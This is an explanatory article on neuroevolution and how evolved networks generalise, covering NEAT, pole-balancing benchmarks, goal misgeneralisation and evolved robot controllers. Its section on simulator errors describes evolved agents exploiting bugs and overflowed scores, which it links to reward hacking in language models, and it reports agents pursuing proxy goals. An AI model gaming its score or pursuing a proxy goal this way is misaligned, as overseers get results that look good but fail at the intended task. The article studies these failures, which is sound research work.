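# Evolved neural networks and how well they generalise beyond their training environment

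## How selection trains a neural network, and what counts as generalising

Neuroevolution uses evolutionary algorithms to set a neural network's weights, its architecture or the rules by which it learns. An evolutionary algorithm searches by varying a population of candidates, scoring them, building the next population from the better ones and repeating the process. Most networks today get their weights from gradient descent instead, which calculates how to change each weight. Researchers have evolved networks since the late 1980s, starting with small controllers for simulated carts and robots, and by 2025 they were applying the method to language models with billions of parameters.

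An evolved network is known to do well only in the conditions in which it was scored. It may not do well in a new room, with a worn-out motor, at a different job, or in the physical world instead of a simulator.

### Networks, weights and policies

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers in it. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple curve and hands the results to the next layer, which does the same with weights of its own. With two layers between input and output:

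h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = f(W₂h₁ + b₂), y = f(W₃h₂ + b₃)

Here x is the input, y is the output, each W is a table of weights and each b is a list of constants. Joining all the Ws and bs gives one long list of numbers, and two networks of the same shape differ only in that list.

When a network controls an agent (a program or robot that acts in an environment), x is what the agent observes and y is what it does. Researchers call a rule that maps x to y in this way a policy. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, 2025), uses the example of a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross randomly generated terrain without falling. Its network takes in 24 numbers (joint angles, ground contacts, ten distance readings) and outputs four, one torque for each motor. The walker earns points for distance and loses a few for motor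 effort, and it usually scores above 300 if it completes the course. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward can serve as the network's fitness, the score the algorithm uses to select networks.

### The evolutionary loop

In the version that opens the textbook's *Introduction*, the loop begins with an initial population of 100 lists of random weights, most of which make the walker fall over. Evaluation runs each network in the simulator and assigns it a fitness. Selection then keeps the best 20 and discards the rest.

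Offspring of the 20 survivors fill the empty places. Crossover makes a new list of weights by taking them at random from two or more parents, in the hope that the child combines their strengths. Mutation changes some weights at random, which brings in values that no survivor had. Once there are 100 networks again, the loop returns to evaluation. It repeats until a network scores high enough or the budget runs out.

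Every part of this process has variants. Keeping a fixed top fraction makes the population converge fast but can reduce its diversity. *The Basics*, another chapter of the textbook, lists less strict rules, such as tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a small group at random and makes the fittest member a parent. Crossover is optional. The genetic algorithm in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use it. It keeps an archive of N networks, adds random noise to the weights of parents drawn from the archive, and retains the fittest N of the archive and offspring together. Evolution strategies keep a single network, score many noisy copies of it and move its weights towards those of the copies that scored well. Mutation can also add neurons and connections, as in NEAT, a method from 2002 that evolves structure along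 with weights.

### What gradient descent does differently

Gradient descent works on one network and needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every weight w, how the error E would change if w moved slightly. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − α · ∂E/∂w

where α sets the size of the step. A network with a million weights thus gets a million separate directions out of one calculation. An evaluation in the evolutionary loop yields a single number for the whole network, with no information about which weight deserves the credit.

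This difference shows when a gradient is available. The textbook compares methods for training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 300 rounds and populations of 101 for the evolutionary methods. Gradient descent reached 98.9% accuracy on test images. The best evolutionary method, a variant that adapts the shape of its own noise, reached 98.1%, and a simple genetic algorithm reached 82.4%. These are single runs, so the 0.8-point gap between the top two may mean little, but the genetic algorithm's deficit of about 16 points is more likely to be meaningful.

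Evolution is mainly useful for problems where the gradient is missing or bad. A game, for example, may give no reward until somebody wins. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains agents from rewards, usually estimates from those rewards how the weights should change, and the estimate gets noisy when a reward comes long after the action that earned it. An evolutionary algorithm doesn't need this estimate because it selects networks by their total reward. It can also handle neurons that switch abruptly on or off, weights that can take only a few values, and changes to the network's structure, which have no gradient because a neuron is either added or not. Evolving structure is harder in practice, though. In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) call architecture a natural problem for evolution but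 observe that the best-performing algorithms don't evolve it, because doing so enlarges the search and because structural mutations easily break a working network.

Evolving a network requires little except a large number of evaluations. The total number of simulated steps is generations × population × episodes per network × steps per episode. A run of 500 generations with 100 networks, each scored on one episode of 1,000 steps, takes 50 million steps. Scoring each network on 16 episodes raises that to 800 million. The evaluations do not depend on one another, so thousands of machines can share them, which shortens the wait without reducing the total.

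### What changes when conditions change

In most of machine learning, researchers test a system on data it has not seen. In reinforcement learning, however, they long tested agents on many standard benchmarks in the same environment the agents had trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a stricter scheme. Each episode has a context, which is a random seed or a list of settings that fixes everything about the agent's world in that episode. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, agents train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range of levels that the generator can produce.

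Generalisation here means maintaining performance in contexts that were not used in training or selection. If the test contexts also come from a different distribution than the training contexts, there is a distribution shift.

The mildest change for the walker is a new starting state, such as another stretch of terrain from the same generator. Changed physics (ice, a heavier leg) alters how its actions work, and changed sensors (a distance reading that drifts) alter what it observes. A new task alters the reward, and a single policy usually cannot succeed at both the old and new tasks without some signal of which one to do. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and only 19 vary the physics, largely because layouts are easier to vary than a physics engine. An unqualified claim that an agent "generalises" therefore often means that it copes with new layouts.

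Moving from simulation to a real robot changes the physics, sensor readings and starting states at once, while the task normally stays the same. *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, the textbook's chapter on control, describes simulations as clean and deterministic, and the real world as noisy, with motors that wear out. The resulting loss of performance is called the reality gap.

Generalisation depends as much on how far the new conditions are from the training conditions as on their type. The same chapter reports that evolved controllers interpolate well within their training range but extrapolate badly beyond it. One example uses an extended version of the video game Flappy Bird, in which gravity, drag and the strength of the two flaps can vary. A controller evolved with variations of up to 20% in these settings coped with little variation beyond that.

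### Tolerating change and adapting to it

An agent can cope with a change in conditions by using a fixed policy that happens to work both before and after the change. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (2023), controllers evolved on a single body did poorly on other bodies, while those evolved on a range of bodies did better across the range. These generalists had no information about which body they were in, and their parameters did not change. There was a trade-off between them and the specialists evolved on a single body.

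Alternatively, the agent can adjust to the conditions it meets. Some agents do this with fixed weights, by using a memory of the episode so far. In the Flappy Bird experiment, the controller was given a second network to represent the current conditions, and it could then fly when conditions varied by up to 75%. The second network's signals hardly changed when the conditions did. It had evolved to translate unfamiliar conditions into familiar ones, so the rest of the controller could work much as before. Other agents change their weights while they run, which researchers call plasticity, and some receive more training.

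Comparisons between methods go wrong when they confuse zero-shot generalisation with adaptation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates zero-shot generalisation, where the agent must perform at once, from transfer learning and meta-learning, where it gets several episodes to adjust. When Nisioti and colleagues switched their agents to a new task in the 2026 experiments, they recorded the return both before any training on that task and at the end of training. A method could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Kirk and colleagues also argue for a fixed policy on practical grounds, because an expensive safety check need happen only once if the policy never changes.

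### The generalisation gap

The usual measure is a subtraction:

gap = mean fitness in training conditions − mean fitness in held-out conditions

In an invented example, three walkers get scores on six terrains. The algorithm uses the scores from terrains 1 and 2 for selection and has no access to the scores from the other four.

| Invented walker | Terrains 1, 2 | Selection mean | Terrains 3, 4, 5, 6 | Held-out mean | Gap |
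|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, 280 | 290 | 150, 120, 210, 160 | 160 | 130 |
| B | 250, 240 | 245 | 240, 230, 250, 220 | 235 | 10 |
| C (stands still) | 10, 10 | 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

Selection picks A, even though it walks worse than B on nearly all the other terrains. If the algorithm had scored both on all six terrains, B would have won by about 238 to 203, but the experimenter would then have needed new terrains to measure a generalisation gap.

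Walker C has the best gap in the table but is useless, which shows the weakness of the measure. The digit experiment provides a real example. The simple genetic algorithm scored 82.1% on its training images and 82.4% on the test images, so its gap was slightly below zero. Gradient descent had a larger gap, 0.9 points, but scored far better on both sets. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance in the test conditions first and the gap second.

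A might have evolved a gait that suits terrains 1 and 2, or it might just have been lucky. Selecting the highest scorers tends to favour lucky walkers. Suppose 100 walkers are equally good, but their scores vary with the terrain they draw, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 points. The top score will then be about 100 points above the true average. If each walker's fitness is the mean of 16 terrains, the standard deviation drops to 10 points and the top score will be only about 25 points too high. Nisioti and colleagues (2026) avoid this upward bias by testing a network with the population's average weights instead of its best member.

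The textbook's results for its walker fit this arithmetic. When each evaluation used one random terrain, the best evolved policy averaged 220 to 230 points over 100 new trials. When fitness was averaged over 16 terrains, the best policy averaged more than 300, but evolving it took 16 times as much simulation. All the terrains came from one generator, so this was the mildest kind of test, and the policy selected on too few conditions still failed it. Adding conditions helps only as far as somebody thinks to include them, and Miikkulainen (2025), in lecture slides for *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, concedes that training on every possible scenario is not feasible.

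### Losing competence, or keeping it for the wrong goal

A large gap does not show how the policy failed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralisation, where the policy acts incompetently in the new conditions, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. An agent that dies at the first obstacle and an agent that crosses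 the whole level but misses the coin behave very differently, but both have a fitness of 0.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports both failures in one agent. The agent had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully. It could observe the penalties it received, but it collected so many that it would have scored better by doing nothing.

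An agent's "goal" here is a description of its behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not require the network to represent a goal internally. The description can still help predict what an agent will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find particular coloured shapes in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations not covered in training. The agents chose consistently enough that a single desirability score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted about 90% of the time which object an agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs.

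The distinction affects which remedy will work. If an agent plans with a model of the world and a model of the reward, a better world model should fix some incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will then plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

The agents in these three studies learnt by gradient-based RL, so the results are not direct evidence about evolved agents. The same logic applies to evolution, though, because Shah and colleagues define the problem for any process that selects functions by a score. Two settings of the weights can do equally well in training but behave very differently afterwards. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same fitness on every level where the coin lies at the far right, so selection cannot favour one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the danger by comparing the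 share of levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy in training with the share that do so in deployment. The worrying case is when the first share is near zero and the second is near one.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. Those levels might be less effective with an evolutionary algorithm. If it scores each network on 16 levels, about 72% of its evaluations will include no level with a randomly placed coin, and in those evaluations a coin-seeker has no advantage. The rare levels would still turn up over many generations, so selection might eventually favour coin-seekers, but more slowly.

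## Evolving weights and structure for pole balancing, 1989 to 2002

The first successful experiments fixed a network's structure and evolved only its weights. In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms* (1989), Montana and Davis trained a network this way to classify sonar images and got better results than with backpropagation. Whitley had tried and failed to train networks with a genetic algorithm a year earlier.

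The sonar network took four measurements of a line on an image, passed them through two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of seven and ten neurons, and judged whether the line was of an interesting type. It had 126 weights, including the constants. Montana and Davis scored each list of weights by its squared error on 236 training examples, so their result shows that selection can fit a network to data, but not how well the network would classify lines outside the training set. A standard test of generalisation came in the 1990s, with a benchmark in which a network balances poles on a cart.

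### Competing conventions

Crossover works best when a given position in the genome means the same thing in both parents, but in neural networks it often doesn't. For example, a network's output might be the sum of the contributions from three hidden neurons, A, B and C. If A contributes 5, B contributes 2 and C contributes −4 for some input, the output is 3. The order of the neurons doesn't affect the sum, so the genomes [A, B, C] and [C, B, A] describe the same function.

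Cutting both genomes after the second neuron and swapping the ends produces the children [A, B, A] and [C, B, C], with outputs of 12 and −6. Both outputs are wrong, even though both parents were right, because each child has two copies of one neuron and none of another. Researchers call this problem competing conventions.

The neurons in a hidden layer of n can be arranged in n! equivalent orders, which is six for three neurons and about 3.6 million for ten. The sonar network, with layers of seven and ten neurons, had about 18 billion equivalent arrangements.

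It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Montana and Davis tried a form of crossover that matched the parents' neurons by their responses to the same inputs before mixing the weights. It did about as well as crossover without the matching. They had expected it to help mainly at the start of a run, before the population became more alike. Whitley argued in 1991 that the many equivalent representations would prevent genetic algorithms from training networks whose weights took up more than 300 bits, a claim that *Training of Neural Networks by means of Genetic Algorithms* disputes.

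The problem gets worse when structure also evolves. Parents may have different numbers of neurons and connections, so there may be no correct order to restore. Some researchers gave up crossover for this reason.

### Two poles and 625 starting states

In pole balancing, a cart runs on a 4.8-metre track with one or two poles hinged to it. The network pushes the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons, 50 times a second. In the two-pole version, the network fails if either pole tips more than 36 degrees from vertical or the cart leaves the track. One pole is a metre long and the other 10 centimetres. This difference makes the task possible, because poles of equal length would respond the same way to every push.

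The hardest version gives the network no information about speed. The network receives only the cart's position and the angles of the two poles, and these can be the same whether a pole leaning two degrees to the right is falling or swinging back up. The network therefore needs a memory of earlier moments, which recurrent connections provide by feeding a neuron's output back into the network at the next step.

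Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996), in *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, solved this version. They also had to deal with a loophole. A controller can keep the poles up without working out any speeds if it jerks the cart rapidly back and forth, so they designed a fitness function that penalises this:

F = 0.1 · (t / 1000) + 0.9 · f₂

Here t is the number of steps, out of 1,000, for which the poles stay up. f₂ is 0.75 divided by the sum, over the last 100 steps, of how far the cart and the long pole are from rest in position and speed. If the poles fall within 100 steps, f₂ is zero. Shaking the cart makes the sum larger and so lowers the fitness.

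Every fitness evaluation begins from the same state, with the long pole leaning slightly. A network could therefore achieve high fitness by balancing the poles from that state alone, so Gruau and his co-authors added a generalisation test for the best network of each generation. The network must first balance the poles for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time, from the usual start. It is then restarted for 1,000 steps from each of 625 states, which combine five values each of the cart's position, the cart's speed, the long pole's angle and the long pole's angular speed. A network that succeeds from at least 200 of these states counts as a solution, and the run ends.

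This is a mild form of distribution shift, because only the starting state changes. The 625 states are also not fully held out. The search continues until a champion passes 200 of them, so every reported winner scores at least 200.

### NEAT

Gruau's team evolved structure as well as weights. Their cellular encoding is indirect, meaning that the genome holds a program of cell divisions that grows the network from a single cell, instead of a list of the network's parts. Cellular encoding solved the task, but Gomez and Miikkulainen cast doubt on the need to evolve structure in *Solving Non-Markovian Control Tasks with Neuro-Evolution* (1999). Their method, Enforced Sub-Populations (ESP), breeds a separate population of neurons for each hidden position in a fixed layout. If the search gets stuck, it restarts with a different number of hidden neurons. ESP needed a fifth as many evaluations as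 cellular encoding.

Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), argued that evolving a network's structure is worthwhile if done properly. Their method, NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT), uses a direct encoding, in which the genome lists each part of the network. Node genes list the inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Each connection gene records where a connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number.

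Mutation can change weights, add a connection between two unconnected nodes, or add a neuron in the middle of an existing connection. When NEAT adds a neuron, it switches off the old connection and creates two new ones. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1, and the connection out of it gets the old weight. The signal passes through almost unchanged, so adding the neuron does little harm to the network's performance at first.

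NEAT uses the innovation numbers to address competing conventions. When a mutation creates a connection, the new gene gets the next number from a counter shared by the whole population, and all its descendants keep that number. If the same mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Two genes with the same number therefore represent the same connection, even if their weights differ. This lets NEAT align two genomes without analysing what any neuron does.

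Stanley and Miikkulainen illustrate this with two parent networks that share three inputs (nodes 1 to 3), an output (node 4) and a hidden neuron (node 5). The second parent also has another hidden neuron (node 6).

| Innovation number | Parent 1 | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1→4 | 1→4 |
| 2 | 2→4 (off) | 2→4 (off) |
| 3 | 3→4 | 3→4 |
| 4 | 2→5 | 2→5 |
| 5 | 5→4 | 5→4 (off) |
| 6 | none | 5→6 |
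| 7 | none | 6→4 |
| 8 | 1→5 | none |
| 9 | none | 3→5 |
| 10 | none | 1→6 |

Genes 1 to 5 match, and the child takes each one from a randomly chosen parent. The other genes come from the fitter parent. If that is parent 2, the child gets genes 6, 7, 9 and 10 but not gene 8. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are "disjoint", which means they have no match in the other parent but fall within the range of numbers both parents cover. Genes 9 and 10 are "excess", because they lie beyond parent 1's last number.

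New structure usually lowers fitness until its weights have had some generations to adjust, and ordinary selection would remove it before then. NEAT protects it by dividing the population into species, whose members compete mainly with one another. The distance between two genomes is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where E is the number of excess genes, D the number of disjoint genes, and W the average difference in weight between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though it can be set to 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20. For two poles without speeds, Stanley and Miikkulainen used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 3, and put genomes in different species if their distance exceeded 4. Suppose that the matching genes of the two parents above differ by 0.5 on average. With N = 1,

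δ = 2 + 3 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5

and the parents belong to different species. (With N = 9, the distance would be about 2.1, and they would belong to the same one.) In practice NEAT compares each genome with one representative of each existing species and puts it in the first species that is close enough.

To stop one species from taking over, NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species. Each species gets offspring in proportion to the sum of these adjusted fitnesses, which equals the average original fitness of its members. A species of 50 networks, each with fitness 0.6, gets twice as many offspring as a species of five, each with fitness 0.3. Without the division, it would get 20 times as many.

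NEAT's populations start with no hidden neurons. Inputs connect straight to outputs, and added structure survives only if it proves useful, so evolution has few weights to search over at each stage. Earlier methods often began with random structures, with many neurons and connections that had not been shown to be useful.

### Faster search, similar generalisation

Stanley and Miikkulainen compared the three methods on two poles without speeds, averaging over 20 runs of each:

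| Method | Population | Evaluations needed | Starts passed, out of 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular encoding | 16,384 | 840,000 | 300 |
| ESP | 1,000 | 169,466 | 289 |
| NEAT | 1,000 | 33,184 | 286 |

NEAT needed about a fifth as many evaluations as ESP and a twenty-fifth as many as cellular encoding, but the scores on the 625 starts did not differ significantly. NEAT's way of evolving structure made the search much faster without producing controllers that coped better with new starts.

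Some of the evolved networks were very compact. One used a single hidden neuron, connected to itself, to detect whether the two poles were moving towards or away from each other. This let it balance the poles without computing the speed of either.

The researchers also tested NEAT with parts removed, on the easier version of the task that includes speeds. The full method needed 3,600 evaluations. Without crossover it needed 5,557, and with random starting structures 23,033. With random starting structures and no speciation, it needed 25,600 and failed in a quarter of runs. With the structure fixed at ten hidden neurons, it failed in 80% of runs and needed 30,239 evaluations in the rest. Crossover contributed least, although lining up genomes for it was one of the main reasons for using innovation numbers. Those innovation numbers also make speciation possible, which mattered a great deal.

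The poor result with a fixed structure is weak evidence against fixed structures in general. ESP also used ten hidden neurons on this task but needed only 3,800 evaluations, which was not statistically significantly different from full NEAT.

### How much the benchmark can show

A year after NEAT, a fixed structure did better on the harder task too. Igel's *Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning Using Evolution Strategies* (2003) used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns from successful mutations which weights to change together. With three hidden neurons in a fixed layout, it needed 6,061 evaluations on average to pass the same tests, less than a fifth of NEAT's figure. The winning networks succeeded from 250 of the 625 starts, slightly fewer than NEAT's.

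In Igel's pilot experiments, many runs produced networks that balanced the poles for 100,000 steps from the usual start but passed the test from fewer than 200 of the other starts. In one typical run, the first network to balance for 100,000 steps appeared after about 9,000 evaluations. The search then moved among networks that generalised to different degrees. Because better generalisation did not raise fitness, the search reduced the size of its mutations and settled among networks that generalised badly.

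Igel fixed this by setting a minimum size for the mutations. In the successful runs with three hidden neurons, a network that could balance for 1,000 steps from the usual start appeared after 3,521 evaluations on average. Finding one that passed both tests took about 2,500 more. Selection on fitness did little to guide this last part of the search, which mostly sampled controllers until one happened to generalise well enough. The scores of 250 to 300 therefore reflect the stopping rule as well as the methods. Igel similarly notes that the score is not directly related to the evolutionary process.

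The highest achievable score is also unclear. Hadjiivanov and Blair (2020), in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*, argue that recovery is physically impossible from some of the starts. They simulated a cart at rest at various points on the track, with the long pole leaning by between 1 and 36 degrees, and pushed it with full force in one direction until it reached the end. If the pole leans by 36 degrees and the cart is 1.2 metres or more from the centre, no push can bring the pole back past vertical before the cart reaches the end of the track.

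Whether this affects the 625 starts depends on how far the pole leans in them. Hadjiivanov and Blair take the five values of each variable to be fractions of its maximum (0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95), which would allow leans of up to 34 degrees. Igel gives exact formulas for the starts, under which the pole leans at most 3.24 degrees and the cart is at most 1.94 metres from the centre. Igel's program was based on code by Gomez, Stanley and Miikkulainen, so his ranges are more likely to be the ones used for the published scores. Even within these ranges, some starts may be unrecoverable. In the worst, the cart is less than half a metre from the end of the track and moving towards it at 1.2 metres per second. One can't read NEAT's score of 286 as a 46% success rate without knowing how many starts are recoverable.

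Hadjiivanov and Blair also consider 1,000 steps too short to show that a controller has a working strategy. They say this is 10 seconds of simulated time, though at 50 pushes a second it would be 20. The objection seems reasonable for the 625 restarts, because a cart could drift slowly towards the end of the track for 1,000 steps without reaching it. It is weaker for the usual start, where the winners had to last for 100,000 steps.

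In their own experiments, which gave the network the speeds as inputs, Hadjiivanov and Blair required a controller to balance for 200,000 steps from each of 99 starts, with the cart up to 1.2 metres from the centre and the pole leaning by up to 15 degrees. All 50 runs succeeded, after 27,547 evaluations on average, and the solutions had about four hidden neurons. When a controller had to cope with only one start, 2,547 evaluations were enough, and most solutions had no hidden neurons. Handling all 99 starts therefore took about 11 times as much search and a larger network. However, because these runs ended only when a controller had mastered all 99 starts, success on them does not measure generalisation beyond them.

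Pole balancing may also be too easy to show the benefits of evolving structure. In *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009) solved the version with two poles and no speed inputs in 1,141 evaluations, using a fixed network with one hidden neuron. This figure is not comparable with NEAT's 33,184 because they did not require the network to pass the 625-state test. On the easiest version, with one pole and speed inputs, guessing all the weights at random took 199 attempts on average, while NEAT took 743. They concluded that evolving structure "does not really pay off" on these tasks and that the field needed harder benchmarks.

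### HyperNEAT and regular networks

One of Igel's findings suggests how a network's structure could help it generalise. The networks learnt much faster without biases, the constants usually added to each neuron's weighted inputs. Igel attributes this to the symmetry of the task. Without biases, and with the activation function Igel used, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the output. A controller that can catch a pole falling to the left can therefore also catch one falling to the right, even if it was trained on only one side.

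Igel could build this symmetry in by hand because it was obvious. HyperNEAT, which Stanley later developed from NEAT with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci, is meant to let evolution find such regularities. It became the best-known indirect encoding for neural networks. It uses compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small networks that turn a position into a value. Given the coordinates (x, y) of a point, for example, a CPPN might output the brightness of an image there. Its neurons can use various curves, such as a bell curve to produce a symmetrical pattern or a sine wave to produce a repeating one.

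Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks*, describes how HyperNEAT turns such patterns into connections. The experimenter first places the neurons of the controlling network at points on a plane. For each pair of neurons, the CPPN takes the four coordinates and outputs the weight of the connection between them:

w = CPPN(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)

NEAT evolves the CPPN and bases its fitness on how well the large network performs its task. Fully connecting two sheets of 40 × 40 neurons takes 2.56 million weights. A direct encoding would need a gene for each weight, but a CPPN with a few dozen connections could set them all.

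Suppose evolution arrives at the function w = exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²). The weight depends only on the distance between two neurons, so the connection from a neuron at 0.2 to one at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.78, and so does the connection from −0.6 to −0.1. The same local pattern repeats across the network. If the network has to find an object in its field of view, what it evolved to do in one place also works in places where the object never appeared during evolution. With a direct encoding, selection does not act on weights that do not affect fitness, so the parts of the network that handle places where the object never appeared could do anything.

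This is the main reason to expect regular networks to generalise better, and it applies only if the new conditions share the regularity. A symmetrical controller suits a healthy four-legged robot, but a robot with one damaged leg may need an asymmetrical one. Clune's *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* investigated how regularity helps generative encodings outperform direct ones, and whether a bias towards regularity hurts on some problems. Stanley and Miikkulainen had chosen a direct encoding for NEAT partly because they feared that an indirect one would bias the search unpredictably.

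Pole balancing offers little evidence on whether indirect encoding affects generalisation, because its networks are too small to contain much repetition. Cellular encoding was the only indirect method in the 2002 comparison, and its score on the 625 starting states was not significantly different from those of the other methods. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues included both NEAT and HyperNEAT in their 2025 experiments on transfer between tasks.

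## Robot controllers evolved in simulation and tested outside it, 1995 to 2015

Errors in a simulator's physics can make a controller fail on a physical robot. The pole-balancing networks did not face this problem because they were tested only in the simulator they evolved in. Evolving controllers on the robot itself also avoids the problem, but it is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which 100 generations on a small wheeled robot took 65 hours. Many researchers therefore evolved controllers in simulation and looked for ways to make them work on physical robots.

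### How selection exploits simulator errors

A controller's fitness in simulation has two parts:

F_sim = F_real + e

A controller's score in simulation is F_real + e, where F_real is how well it would do on the robot and e is the error the simulator adds. Selection acts only on this sum, so it favours controllers with large positive errors as well as those that would do well on the robot. If F_real and e vary independently across the population and are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the top scorer's lead over the mean comes from error.

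A simulator error recurs every time the controller does whatever triggers it, so more trials do not average it out, although they do average out the luck that inflates the scores of the best walkers on random terrain. Offspring inherit the behaviour that triggers the error, and further mutations can make the error larger.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolved behaviours that relied on simulator errors. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures made of jointed blocks. His simulator calculated their motion with a simple method that worked well for ordinary movements but built up errors in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

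A later simulator of soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back up. This push added free energy, which the robots used to vibrate across the ground until the researchers increased the damping, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

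In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, giving higher scores to programs that put less stress on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the calculated force overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

Lehman and his co-authors chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens. But the swimmers do show why checking a simulator against ordinary behaviour is not enough, since selection can move the population towards behaviour that nobody checked. (The fitness function can also be at fault, a problem known as reward hacking in language models. Sims's first land creatures, scored on average speed, grew tall and simply fell over.)

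Circuits evolved on real hardware, without a simulator, can also depend on conditions that happened to hold in every evaluation. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signals apart. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly, but Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperatures in the lab and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

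### Noise and minimal simulations

An early remedy was to add noise to the simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under 6 cm across, using measurements from a real one. They evolved networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp, with no noise, the amount measured on the robot, or twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level, then scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

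| Noise in the simulation | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five runs, but the same level of noise scored best on both tasks, and individual controllers show why. Without noise, one network evolved to circle the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real Khepera never turns exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where the network took no sensor readings.

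Controllers could also come to depend on noise if the simulation had too much of it. When one light-seeker faced the lamp, two of its sensors were lit too weakly to drive it forwards. In the double-noise simulation, random fluctuations raised both readings often enough to keep it moving. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

Two years later, Jakobi concluded more generally that controllers can evolve to depend on noise that is present in every trial, because such noise is itself a reliable feature of the simulation. The simulation's features therefore need to vary from one trial to the next. Fitness is an average over several trials, so a controller that depends on a feature that changes between trials will score badly in some of them.

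Jakobi's method starts with a short list of interactions that the robot needs for its task, such as how its wheels respond to commands. The simulation models these roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that controllers have to tolerate inaccuracy. The rest of the simulation is filler, and it varies so much that controllers do best to ignore it. If this works, the simulation can be crude, or "minimal", as Jakobi called it.

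One test used a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the Khepera from one side as it drove up the first corridor, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, had two straight corridors instead of a T-maze and moved the robot abruptly from one to the other. After the move, there was a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening, so the simulation made the sensor readings from that area sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random. Corridor widths varied between 13 and 23 cm, and a random offset to the wheel speeds made the robot veer.

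Evolution in simulation took about four hours, while the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then put one typical evolved network on the Khepera robot, which chose correctly in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

In a second, harder test, a robot with a camera, suspended from a gantry, had to approach a white triangle and not a white square. Earlier controllers, evolved on the gantry itself, were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. Jakobi's simulation assumed only that a pixel showing a black wall returns a value from 0 to 13, and one showing a white shape returns 14 or 15. The simulation changed how it generated values within those ranges from trial to trial, and made pixels showing the floor or ceiling unreliable throughout. Under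 the flashing lamps, the network evolved in this simulation succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left.

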